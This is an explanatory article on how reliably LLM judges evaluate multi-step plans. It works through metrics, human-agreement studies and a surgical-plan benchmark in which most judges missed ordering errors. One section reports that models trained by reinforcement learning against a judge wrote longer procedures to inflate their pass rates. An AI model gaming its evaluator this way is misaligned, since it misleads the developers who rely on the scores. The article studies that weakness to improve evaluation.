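# LLM Judges of Multi-Step Plans: How Reliable They Are and Which Ordering Errors They Miss

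## Plans, ordering constraints and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score, compare, or accept and reject another system's output. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write has no single right answer that a simple program could look up. This is true of plans, such as instructions for fitting a kitchen, a protocol for an operation, or the list of actions that a software agent will carry out on somebody's computer. Increasingly, when one language model writes a plan, a second one decides whether it is any good.

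A plan is a sequence of steps meant to reach a stated goal from a stated starting point. Unlike most other texts, a plan can be useless or dangerous even when every step is correct and necessary, because two of the steps are in the wrong order. LLM judges often miss these ordering errors. Measuring how often they do requires some terms from language model evaluation and from the much older field of automated planning.

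### How people ask a judge for a verdict

In the simplest format, the judge reads one plan and returns a single score or verdict, on a scale chosen by whoever writes the prompt. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares accept/reject, a scale of 1 to 5 and a scale of 0 to 100, converting all three to the range from 0 to 1 (a 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75). A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Step order isn't listed and presumably falls under accuracy, but an 8 out of 10 could mean a very clear plan that would give the reader a fatal electric shock, or a plan that works but is a bit clumsy.

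In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two plans and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in the early and influential study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noted that scoring answers one at a time may miss subtle differences, and that the scores may shift when the judge model changes, but that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of candidates (ten plans make 45 pairs). Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, so the usual precaution is to ask twice, once in each order. A more basic limit for plans is that a comparison yields a winner or a tie even when neither plan would work.

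A rubric breaks the verdict into separate yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe this format as increasingly popular, more granular and easier to interpret than one overall score. A judge using a rubric can still favor its own output. Even on criteria that a program could check, they found that a judge can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when it wrote the output. A rubric also covers only what its author thought to include, which matters a great deal when judging the order of steps.

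Finally, the judge can be given a reference solution known to be good. This helped a lot in an early test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the answers' positions swapped. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when asked to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. But unlike a mathematics question, which usually has one answer, a plan usually has many acceptable orders, so a judge that treats every departure from the reference plan as a mistake will reject good plans.

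People also combine these formats. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a single student solution using both a rubric and a reference answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of LLM judging, that a judge in any format can also explain its verdict or suggest improvements.

### Preconditions, effects and six household jobs

Planning researchers describe each step by its preconditions, which must be true before anyone can do the step, and its effects, which are whatever the step makes true or false. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, set out the standard definitions. A state is the set of everything true at a given moment. A step is applicable if its preconditions hold in the current state. Doing it produces the next state:

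next state = (current state − what the step makes false) + what the step makes true

A plan is valid if every step is applicable when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

Suppose somebody wants to replace a broken wall socket, plant a sapling and take the recycling out to the kerb. At the start, the power is on, the garden has no hole for the sapling and the recycling is indoors. At the end, the power should be on again.

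| Step | What must be true first | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Switch off the circuit | The power is on | The power is off |
| B. Replace the socket | The power is off | The new socket is in |
| C. Switch the circuit back on | The power is off | The power is on |
| D. Dig a hole | The garden has no hole | The hole is open |
| E. Plant the sapling | The hole is open | The sapling is in the ground and the hole is filled |
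| F. Take the recycling out | The recycling is indoors | The recycling is at the kerb |

An ordering constraint requires one step to come before another because the plan would otherwise fail or be unsafe. In this plan, A must come before B, B before C, and D before E, while F can go anywhere.

Six steps can be arranged in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Only one of the six possible orders of steps A, B and C is right, and only one of the two possible orders of D and E is right, so one in twelve of the 720 orders, or 60, is valid. The other 660 fail even though they contain every correct step and no wrong ones.

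Suppose a judge scores each plan on six criteria, one for each step in the table, such as whether the plan switches off the circuit and whether it replaces the socket. All 720 orders score six out of six. Better models or stricter wording won't fix this, because the checklist depends only on which steps are present, and all 720 plans contain the same ones. The checklist does catch content errors, meaning a step that is missing, wrong or does not belong in the plan in any order. Deleting step A lowers the score to five, but moving it to the end leaves the score at six, even though that plan is arguably worse to give to a trusting reader than the one without step A. Catching this ordering error takes criteria about pairs of steps, such as whether the circuit goes off before work on the socket starts, or a judge that tracks the state of the house from step to step.

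Real plans can be harder than this, because steps repeat. Sarrof and colleagues describe a robot that has to swap two balls between two rooms. Dropping a ball drains the robot's battery, and moving recharges it. So after the robot puts down one ball, it has to drive to the other room and back before it can pick up the ball beside it. A reviewer who removed this round trip as redundant would break the plan.

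### Checking a plan by hand

Checking validity is mechanical once someone has written down the preconditions and effects. In the order A, D, B, F, C, E, the power is on at the start, so A is applicable and turns it off. D requires a garden without a hole, and there is no hole yet, so D is applicable and digs one. B requires the power to be off, and it still is, since digging didn't affect it. F is also applicable. C requires the power to be off and turns it back on. E requires an open hole, which D has dug. At the end the socket is new, the power is on, the sapling is in the ground and the recycling is out. That matches the goal, so the plan is valid, even though it moves between the house and the garden inefficiently.

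A wrong order can make this walk fail in two ways. The simpler one is that a step comes before its precondition has been established. In D, B, A, C, E, F, the digging succeeds, but B's precondition is false because the power is still on, so the check stops at B. Kumar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that it should stop there because the state is undefined after an impossible step, so any later errors are consequences of the first one and not separate faults.

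The other way is easier to overlook. In the order A, C, B, D, E, F, somebody switches the circuit off, switches it back on, and then replaces the socket. Step A establishes the condition that B needs, but C undoes it before B begins. A reviewer who checks only whether the plan turns the power off before the work on the socket will pass this plan, even though it has someone handling live wires. The reviewer should check whether the condition still holds when the step begins.

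A later step can also undo part of the goal. If someone mops the hall and then carries the sapling through it in muddy boots, each step is possible, but the hall ends up dirty again. So the check has to include the final state.

Programs called plan validators step through formally written plans in the same way. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe one that checked the several thousand plans produced at an international planning competition. They use the same two-part definition of validity, in which the plan must be executable and its final state must satisfy the goal. Kumar and Cohen use a weaker definition, calling a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule and "successful" only if it also reaches the goal. In their simplest test, on a small grid with two rooms, 16% of the plans that the model DeepSeek V3 wrote without examples were valid in this weaker sense, but none were successful,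 so none would be valid under the stricter definition.

### Hard order and preferred order

Most people would advise doing the socket before the garden in the Saturday plan, so as not to handle electrical fittings with muddy hands. The advice is reasonable, but a plan that ignores it still works.

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, built this distinction into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. Every valid plan must satisfy the hard constraints. Soft constraints express preferences, and breaking one adds a penalty set by the user, which makes the plan worse but not invalid. Gerevini and Long also allow for hard constraints that aren't physical limits, such as safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures. Turning off the power before replacing a socket is a hard constraint of this kind, since a person can physically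 replace one on a live circuit. Digging a hole before planting a tree in it is also a hard constraint, but a physical one.

If a judge confuses the two kinds and treats "socket before garden" as a rule, the order A, B, C, D, E becomes fixed and only F can move. The judge would then accept only 6 of the 60 valid plans and reject the other 54. Human graders can make the same mistake and label a sound plan as faulty, particularly in fields with strong conventions.

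Whether an ordering constraint is hard or only preferred depends on the goal and the circumstances. If the recycling lorry comes at eight in the morning, for example, step F is no longer free to go anywhere in the plan. Whoever tests a judge therefore has to decide which constraints are hard before collecting verdicts, because otherwise nothing determines which verdicts were wrong.

### Measuring a judge

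Suppose that experts have labelled 100 plans, 80 of them valid and 20 invalid, and a judge then gives its own verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 valid plans | 76 | 4 |
| 20 invalid plans | 14 | 6 |

Percentage agreement, often called accuracy, is the share of plans on which the judge and the experts agree. Here it is 76 + 6 out of 100, or 82%. A judge that accepted every plan without reading it would score 80%, only two points lower.

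Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts accept 80% of the plans and the judge accepts 90%, so two raters accepting plans at random at those rates would agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The judge and the experts agree 82% of the time. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

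Correlation applies to scores and runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. If experts rank four plans 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. Spearman's correlation ignores how high the scores are. If the experts score the four plans 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 3 the judge passes the second plan, which the experts failed.

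For ordering errors, two simpler numbers are more informative. The detection rate is the share of invalid plans that the judge rejects, here 6 of 20 (30%). The acceptance rate is the share of valid plans that it accepts, here 76 of 80 (95%). A judge can get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every plan, or a perfect acceptance rate by accepting every plan. Youden's J therefore adds the two rates and subtracts 1, which here gives 0.30 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.25. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts every plan scores 0, as do a coin flip and the checklist of steps on the 720 Saturday plans.

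Another advantage of J is that it doesn't depend on the share of bad plans in the test. If this judge's two rates stay the same but half the plans are valid and half invalid, agreement falls from 82% to about 63%. With 95 valid plans in every 100, agreement rises to about 92%, while kappa falls to 0.22. J is 0.25 in every case. Kappa's problems with imbalanced data are well known, and *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses a related coefficient, Gwet's AC2, for that reason.

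All of these figures depend on the quality of their labels. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers usually validate judges by their correlation with human ratings, although the instructions and criteria behind those ratings are often vague or inconsistent. They also distinguish reliability in the strict sense, which is getting the same result on repeated measurement, from validity, which is measuring the right thing. A judge that accepts the live-wire plan every time is perfectly reliable in that sense, but not valid. The labelling problem is partly avoidable for ordering errors. If someone can write down the preconditions and effects of each step, a plan can be labelled by checking its steps in order, without relying on anyone's opinion of its quality.

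Many papers report "sensitivity" and "specificity", but comparing these figures requires knowing which class each paper calls positive. Pombal and colleagues treat a satisfied criterion as positive, so for them a false positive is a failure that the judge missed. Under that convention, the judge in the table has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 30%. A paper about finding errors may well call the faulty plans positive, which swaps the two figures. The choice doesn't affect J, but it does change the popular F1 score, which combines the share of positives that the judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. For this judge, F1 is 0.89 if "valid" is positive and 0.40 if "invalid" is.

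## How closely judges agree with human experts

Researchers measure a judge against people by having several people label the same plans independently, then comparing the judge's verdicts with their labels. The result means little unless we also know how often the people agree with each other. If two careful readers agree on 80% of plans, the judge can match only one of them on the other 20%, so no judge can average more than 90% agreement with the two.

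The human raters' expertise also matters. A crowd worker can see that a recipe leaves out turning on the oven, but probably not that a surgical plan calls for clamping a blood vessel too late.

### Two hundred how-to procedures

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) checked their judges in unusual detail in *How2Everything*. They extracted 351,000 procedures on 14 topics from web pages, with examples ranging from cooking a Bolivian pork stew to selling a share in a jointly owned flat. They filtered out lists whose steps could go in any order, so order should matter in most of the remaining procedures. A language model writes its own version of a procedure from the goal, the materials and the required number of steps. The judge compares this version with the original and looks for critical failures.

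A critical failure is any deviation from the original serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable, such as an omission, an extra action, a contradiction or severe vagueness. A procedure with even one critical failure fails. Harmless differences are allowed, such as a different message on a terracotta pot made as a gift. In the flat example, the original has the seller notify the co-owners and wait 30 days in case they want to buy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version left out the wait, so the judge failed it.

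This list doesn't include wrong order. A version that sold the share first and then waited 30 days would presumably count as an "other deviation". Chang and colleagues also have no category for order in their description of common failures, which covers missing actions, missing or wrong quantities, unsafe or invalid actions, and contradictions.

The human labels came from three crowd workers, whom Chang and colleagues recruited through the website Prolific and paid an average of $28 an hour. The workers were not domain experts, and the 200 procedures they labelled excluded any that needed specialist knowledge. The results therefore apply to everyday instructions and provide little evidence about tasks such as surgery or wiring a factory.

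Five LLM judges agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of the procedures. Individual annotators, each compared with the others, reached 84.7% to 88.5%. The best judge was GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Its published percentages imply that the majority found 98 procedures flawed and 102 sound, and that GPT-5 rejected 82 of the flawed ones (a detection rate of 84%) and accepted 84 of the sound ones (an acceptance rate on valid plans of 82%), which gives a Youden's J of 0.66. GPT-5's 83% agreement is well above the 51% that a judge would reach by accepting everything. The estimate is rough, because with 200 procedures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 88%, which covers most of the human range.

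Judging 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 costs about $15, and the model behind a commercial service can change. Chang and colleagues therefore trained How2Judge, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of the 200 procedures, for a J of 0.61, and with GPT-5 on 90.5%. It presumably learned some of GPT-5's mistakes from those verdicts.

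How2Judge can also be inconsistent. In one published example, it failed a laboratory protocol by Gemini 2.5 Pro for underspecifying the heating and cooling programme, but passed one by Claude Opus 4.5 whose only instruction for the programme was to run it "with appropriate cycling conditions". The original protocol lists every temperature and time.

The originals can be wrong too. Chang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, check whether each one would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%. So perhaps one verdict in thirty rests on a faulty reference, or more if GPT-4.1 misses the same errors as the judges.

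### The human ceiling

Chang and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, this measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In early pilots it was 0.273, so the annotators disagreed 73% as often as people labelling at random. Many treated any difference from the original as critical. Others overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. LLM judges are often criticized for the same mistake.

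Chang and colleagues then rewrote the training material, and the final version covered five critical failures and six harmless variations. They also gave candidates a short test and kept the three who understood the task best. Alpha rose to 0.593. Some of that improvement probably came from the selection and not the training. The human range of 84.7% to 88.5% therefore describes three people chosen because they understood this particular definition, and a random group of readers would likely agree less.

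When labels are split almost evenly, an alpha of 0.593 means that two annotators agreed on about 80% of procedures. The human figures of 84.7% to 88.5% are higher, presumably because they compare each annotator with the combined verdict of the other two and leave out procedures on which those two disagreed. If so, the human figures come from slightly easier procedures than the judges' figures, and the gap between GPT-5 and a person is smaller than it looks.

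Agreement was much lower on where a procedure first goes wrong, with an alpha of 0.307. It is likely to be even lower for ordering errors, because the error can usually be attributed to either of two steps. If a plan replaces a socket and then switches off the power, one reader will say that the socket was replaced too early and another that the power was switched off too late, and both are right. The step-by-step check of preconditions avoids this problem because it always stops at the first step that cannot be done. Anyone comparing a judge's explanations with human ones should settle on a rule like this beforehand.

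Newer models may agree with people more often than GPT-5 did, but the quality of the human labels still limits how high agreement can go. Raising that limit requires clearer definitions, better-informed annotators or more annotators.

### Household jobs, web agents and call centres

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 307 household tasks, such as opening a stuck jar when the usual tools are missing and the user dislikes most of the alternatives. Three LLM judges scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, including logical step ordering. Eight annotators with PhD-level education, none of them crowd workers, then scored the final plans from 240 runs in the same way.

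The human score exactly matched the average of the three judges at least 60% of the time on six dimensions, including step ordering, but not on physical plausibility or effectiveness. Across all dimensions, more than 80% of human scores were within one point of the judges' average. Only one person scored each plan, so there is no measure of agreement between humans to compare these figures with.

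The agreement on step ordering may be less impressive than it sounds. Physical plausibility and effectiveness are also where the plans often failed. GPT-5's plan for fixing a lamp with damaged wiring, for example, was to tie a bag over the plug, write a warning on the bag and put the lamp away in a box. If nearly every plan deserves a 4 or 5 for order, the judges and the humans will agree about order even if neither looks closely.

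Order also plays no direct part in whether a plan passes. To pass, a plan needs an average score of 4 on each of four dimensions: tool feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Liu and colleagues define an effective plan as one that would accomplish the task if each step succeeded. A plan to plant a sapling and then dig the hole for it meets this definition, because the definition assumes that each step succeeds even when the order makes that impossible.

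In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used GPT-5 nano to judge whether agents operating a web browser had completed each subgoal and then the whole task. They checked 50 verdicts of each kind by hand and agreed with 41 of the subgoal verdicts (82%) and 43 of the final ones (86%). With samples this small, the true agreement rate for subgoals could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

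These verdicts are also about execution. The judge had access to the agent's actions and the final page. By that point, an ordering error has usually caused a visible failure, such as an attempt to pay for an empty basket. A judge that evaluates a plan in advance has to predict that failure. Aghzal and colleagues also used a model to compare plans with human-written ones, but they manually checked only the verdicts on execution.

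*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) comes closest to using domain experts. The researchers work with Observe.AI, a company that analyses call-centre conversations, and its in-house annotators labelled the data. The plans combine database queries with searches of call transcripts to answer business questions, such as how quality scores compare across unresolved calls.

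On 80 questions, a judge comparing the final answers of three systems matched the human verdict 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.65). This was close to the agreement between two human annotators, who matched each other 82.5% of the time (kappa 0.69). The judge did not score plans, so the result does not show how well judges agree with humans on plans.

Nathan and colleagues validated their plan judges separately, also on 80 questions. One judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4, gave each plan one of seven grades from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", and its average F1 score against the human grades was 0.92. Agreement was high partly because the humans and the judge both based the grade mainly on how many steps a plan shares with a reference plan, which left little room for judgment. More than 95% overlap is extremely good, and 30% or less is extremely bad. Shuffling the steps doesn't change the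 overlap, just as it didn't change the checklist score for any of the 720 orders of the Saturday plan.

The other judge scored seven criteria separately, and Nathan and colleagues checked whether it ranked three versions of a plan as the annotators did. On dependencies between steps, it agreed with the human ranking more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but each step in these plans lists the numbers of the earlier steps it needs, and a program rejects impossible lists before the judge sees them. Someone reading ordinary instructions has to work out the dependencies unaided. Agreement was lower, at 79%, on whether each step was a single executable operation, and only 66% when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.

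Medicine has many more comparisons with true experts, though few of them concern the order of steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLM judges, covering tasks such as decision support, clinical notes and medical questions. Studies that validated the judge against people often found moderate to strong alignment with experts, but it varied substantially by task. The studies measured alignment in different ways, including percentage agreement, kappa and correlation. A hospital that wants to check the order of steps in treatment plans therefore shouldn't rely on a good average across clinical notes and exam questions.

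### Same ranking, different marks

Two judges can agree almost perfectly on which model writes better plans and still disagree widely on how many plans work. Chang and colleagues had three judges score the same procedures, which three models wrote before and after extra training. The table shows the percentage of procedures each judge passed.

| Model that wrote the procedures | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
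|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 27.1 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 32.6 | 20.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 43.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 48.6 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, after training | 37.9 | 31.7 | 20.3 |

How2Judge and GPT-5 rank the six rows identically. Gemini swaps one pair, which it scores only 0.2 points apart, so its Spearman correlation with the other two is 0.94. Yet Gemini passes only about half as many procedures as How2Judge.

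Any of these judges would do for choosing between models. But the share of the untrained Qwen3 8B's instructions that actually work comes out at 39% or 20%, depending on the judge. Correlation can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so finding out requires human labels, which can also be used to correct a judge's average score.

In the call-centre study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both agreed closely with the human grades, with average F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.88. But when each ranked 14 models by the quality of their plans, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.60. Eight of the 14 models had scored between 81 and 84 out of 100 in the main test, so small differences between the judges were enough to change their order.

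The same judge can rank a model very differently when the scoring method changes. Of 14 models graded by Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini had the largest share of plans in the top two grades. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead scored the seven criteria separately and added up the scores, o3-mini came second to last. Nathan and colleagues had validated both methods against human labels.

### Training a model to please the judge

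Agreement figures come from plans that people labeled, and may not hold once a model is trained to satisfy the judge. Chang and colleagues used How2Judge in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn a reward. A procedure earned a reward if How2Judge passed it. In the main runs, the models also earned a reward for staying close to the length of the original procedure.

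In preliminary runs without the length reward, Qwen3 4B wrote procedures 1.34 times as long as the originals and passed 54% of the time, compared with 44% when length was controlled. Qwen3 8B wrote procedures 1.53 times as long as the originals and passed 67% of the time, compared with 49%. Chang and colleagues treat the additional gains as gaming.

Length itself probably raises the judge's scores. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a procedure more wordily, while trying not to add information, could raise its score. Even with length controls in place, procedures that were ten percentage points longer relative to the original had about 16% higher odds of passing, after adjusting for topic, number of steps and materials. But a longer procedure can also be a better one, since severe vagueness counts as a critical failure and details such as an oven temperature take words. Only new human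 labels on the longer procedures could show how much of the gain was real.

Scores from two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also showed that the length-controlled models had improved. Checking with a different judge is sensible, but it won't catch a weakness that all the judges share.

### What 91% agreement can hide

None of these studies reports how often its judge caught ordering errors. A judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still miss most of them. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are misordered and the other 90 are valid. A judge that accepts 9 of the misordered plans and gets everything else right would still be correct on 91% of the plans.

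| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 valid plans | 90 | 0 |
| 10 misordered plans | 9 | 1 |

The judge agrees with human experts 91% of the time, a higher rate than any individual annotator's in *How2Everything*, but it detects only 10% of flawed plans. At these acceptance rates, chance alone would produce 89.2% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.17. Youden's J is 0.10.

The web-agent study could contain a gap like this, since it reports only how many verdicts the researchers agreed with in total. *How2Everything* is better because it separates flawed procedures from sound ones and has about as many of each, but it doesn't separate ordering errors from other flaws. GPT-5 missed 16 of the 98 flawed procedures, a detection rate of 84%. If ten of the 98 were misordered, all ten could be among the 16 it missed.

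An auditor should therefore ask for the detection rate on misordered plans alone, and for the number of plans behind it.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing a judge's 83% with a human's 85% doesn't show whether the judge is good enough to replace the human. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

1. At least three people label the same plans, ideally 30 or more, and so does the judge.
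2. Set one person aside. For each plan, work out what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Count the plans on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the plans on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Dividing each count by the number of plans gives two "advantage probabilities".
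4. Test whether the judge's probability is greater than the person's minus a margin, called ε (epsilon). The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

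The advantage of this test is that it doesn't penalize the judge for disagreeing with people who often disagree with each other. Chang and colleagues had enough data to run it, with three annotators and 200 procedures, but they compared percentages instead.

Suppose that three experts label the same 100 plans as the judge with 91% agreement, and that they make no mistakes. Whichever expert is set aside, the judge ties with them on 91 plans and loses on the 9 misordered plans that it accepted. The expert's advantage probability is therefore 1.00 and the judge's is 0.91. The difference of 0.09 is well inside the expert margin of 0.2, and the result is highly significant (p is about 0.0001). The judge passes against all three experts, so it may replace them under this test even though it misses nine of the ten misordered plans.

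With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, the same judge fails because 0.09 is not significantly below 0.1. The test is therefore more lenient when human labels are more expensive. This makes sense if the aim is to save money on labels, but a wrong order often does the most harm in plans that need an expert. Auditors don't have to use the suggested margins, and 0.2 seems far too generous for surgical plans.

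A smaller margin still wouldn't help much if misordered plans were rarer, say 2 in 100. It is better to run the test only on misordered plans, using at least 30. On those plans, the same judge has an advantage probability of about 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the experts, and fails under any of the suggested margins.

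## How often judges accept plans with steps in the wrong order

Few studies count misordered plans separately from other bad plans. In the most direct one, which is about surgery, five of the six LLM judges caught fewer than 40% of the ordering errors. One of those five, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accepted roughly nine in ten plans whose only fault was the order of the steps. However, the judges had to work out much of the correct order themselves, which makes the result harder to interpret.

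### Two surgeons' rules for a gastric bypass

In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on plans for a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass. In this keyhole operation for weight loss, the surgeon staples off a small pouch at the top of the stomach and joins it to the small intestine. The plans use the vocabulary of MultiBypass140, a collection of 140 recorded operations that surgeons had divided into 11 phases and 45 finer steps. Two surgeons experienced in the operation wrote down the ordering requirements implicit in the collection's protocol, leaving out disputed points and the preferences of particular hospitals.

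The phase that tests the new join for leaks, for example, has four mandatory steps: the surgeon places a tube in the stomach pouch, clamps the bowel below the join, injects dye and looks for escaping dye. The clamp must come before the dye, and the inspection after it. A plan may also include a few extra steps, such as stopping a bleed or rinsing the area, but these two may come only after clamping has begun. No core test step may reappear after the last inspection. A plan is valid only if it satisfies every rule for its phase.

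Li and colleagues built 199 invalid plans and 191 valid ones, many of which depart from the standard sequence without breaking a rule. Their published percentages imply that 71 of the invalid plans contain only ordering errors, 68 contain only content errors and 60 contain both. The rules alone determine each plan's label.

The table gives the counts behind the percentages for all six judges. Youden's J here combines the detection rate on the 71 misordered plans with the acceptance rate on the 191 valid plans.

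| Judge | Ordering errors caught (of 71) | Content errors caught (of 68) | Plans with both caught (of 60) | Valid plans accepted (of 191) | J for ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 58 | 59 | 190 | 0.11 |
| GPT 5.2 | 13 | 66 | 60 | 186 | 0.16 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 57 | 66 | 60 | 118 | 0.42 |
| Hulu-Med 32B | 6 | 40 | 45 | 189 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 58 | 57 | 155 | 0.16 |
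| GPT-4o | 27 | 62 | 56 | 160 | 0.22 |

Gemini's first figure is slightly uncertain because its published total for invalid plans is two higher than the sum of the three groups. Gemini may have caught 10 ordering errors instead of 8, which would raise its detection rate from 11% to 14%.

With 71 plans, the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate are about 6% to 21% for Gemini, 11% to 29% for GPT 5.2 and 70% to 88% for Claude. These intervals are based on the assumption that the plans are independent. They are probably a little too narrow, because Li and colleagues constructed the errors systematically from the same few phases, but the gap between Claude and the other two is still far too large to be due to chance.

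Gemini behaved much like the hypothetical judge with 91% agreement in the previous section. Across all 390 plans, Gemini agreed with the rules about 81% of the time, GPT 5.2 about 83%, and Claude 77%. Ranking the six judges by overall agreement would therefore put Claude fourth, although its J for ordering errors is nearly twice that of the next best judge.

Claude isn't an obvious choice either, since it rejected 73 of the 191 valid plans. It did better than chance, catching 57 of the 71 misordered plans, when it would have caught about 27 if it had rejected them at the same rate as valid ones. But if a hospital gave it 10 misordered plans and 90 valid ones, at these rates it would reject about 8 of the misordered plans and 34 of the valid ones, so roughly four in five of its rejections would be wrong. A surgeon reviewing those rejections may soon stop reading them.

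GPT 5.2 caught all 60 plans with both kinds of error, but this is weak evidence that it can detect misordered steps, because it could have caught them from the content errors alone. Combining these plans with the purely misordered ones would raise its detection rate from 18% to 56% (73 of 131).

Medical training didn't help Hulu-Med, an open model built for medicine, which caught the fewest ordering errors and the fewest content errors. OpenAI's older model, GPT-4o, caught twice as many ordering errors as the newer GPT 5.2, but it wrongly rejected 31 valid plans, compared with 5 for GPT 5.2. Their J values are too close to rank the two models at this sample size.

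### Dye before the clamp

In one of the misordered plans, the surgeon injects the dye before clamping the bowel. The plan has all four mandatory steps and no irrelevant ones.

A sealed section of bowel is a precondition for the injection, but the plan clamps the bowel only afterwards. The clamp keeps the dye next to the join, so that a leak shows up as dye outside the bowel. If the dye is injected first, it can run down the intestine before the surgeon applies the clamp. The surgeon then sees no dye outside the bowel and concludes that the join is sound, when the test may have had little chance of finding a leak.

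ChatGPT nevertheless judged the plan correct, on the grounds that all the steps required for the test were present. This is the same error as with the checklist for the Saturday plan. (Whether a judge's stated reason is the real cause of its verdict is a separate question, which belongs with the reasons why judges miss these errors.)

None of the 45 steps removes the clamp, so no leak-test plan can unclamp the bowel too soon. A plan with that error would presumably be at least as hard for a judge that looks mainly at which steps are present.

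### What the judges had to go on

The study's biggest problem is that the judges never saw the ordering rules. Li and colleagues withheld them deliberately, because a judge given the rules would only be checking plans against them. The judges received the goal of each phase and a description of each step. A judge that accepts a misordered plan may therefore lack knowledge of the constraint, or may have that knowledge and fail to apply it. The results don't show which, so they don't indicate whether to give the judge the rules or to change the method or replace the judge.

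Some of the constraints are hard to guess. For example, in the phase that creates the stomach pouch, the rules require the surgeon to open the stomach before the vertical stapling. A judge relying on general medical knowledge could easily accept either order.

The table's comparison of ordering and content errors is also less fair than it looks. For content, the prompt listed the allowed steps of each phase, marked the mandatory ones, and told the judge to reject any plan that lacked a mandatory step or included a step belonging only to another phase. Catching a content error therefore mostly meant checking the plan against the list. The judges had no such list for order, so some of the difference between GPT 5.2's 97% on content and 18% on order comes from having less information about order.

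In their prompt, Li and colleagues also told the judges to reject a plan for its order only if that order made the goal of the phase impossible, and to ignore unusual or debatable sequences. The labels are stricter. A plan that rinses the area before clamping the bowel breaks a rule and is labelled invalid, though that order hardly makes a leak test impossible. A judge that followed its instructions would accept this plan and be marked wrong. The paper doesn't divide the 71 ordering errors by the rule they break, so we can't tell how many of the misses were reasonable answers to the prompt. The mismatch is odd, because Li and colleagues argue that completing an operation and following its safety protocol are different things, and that only the second is the right target for evaluation.

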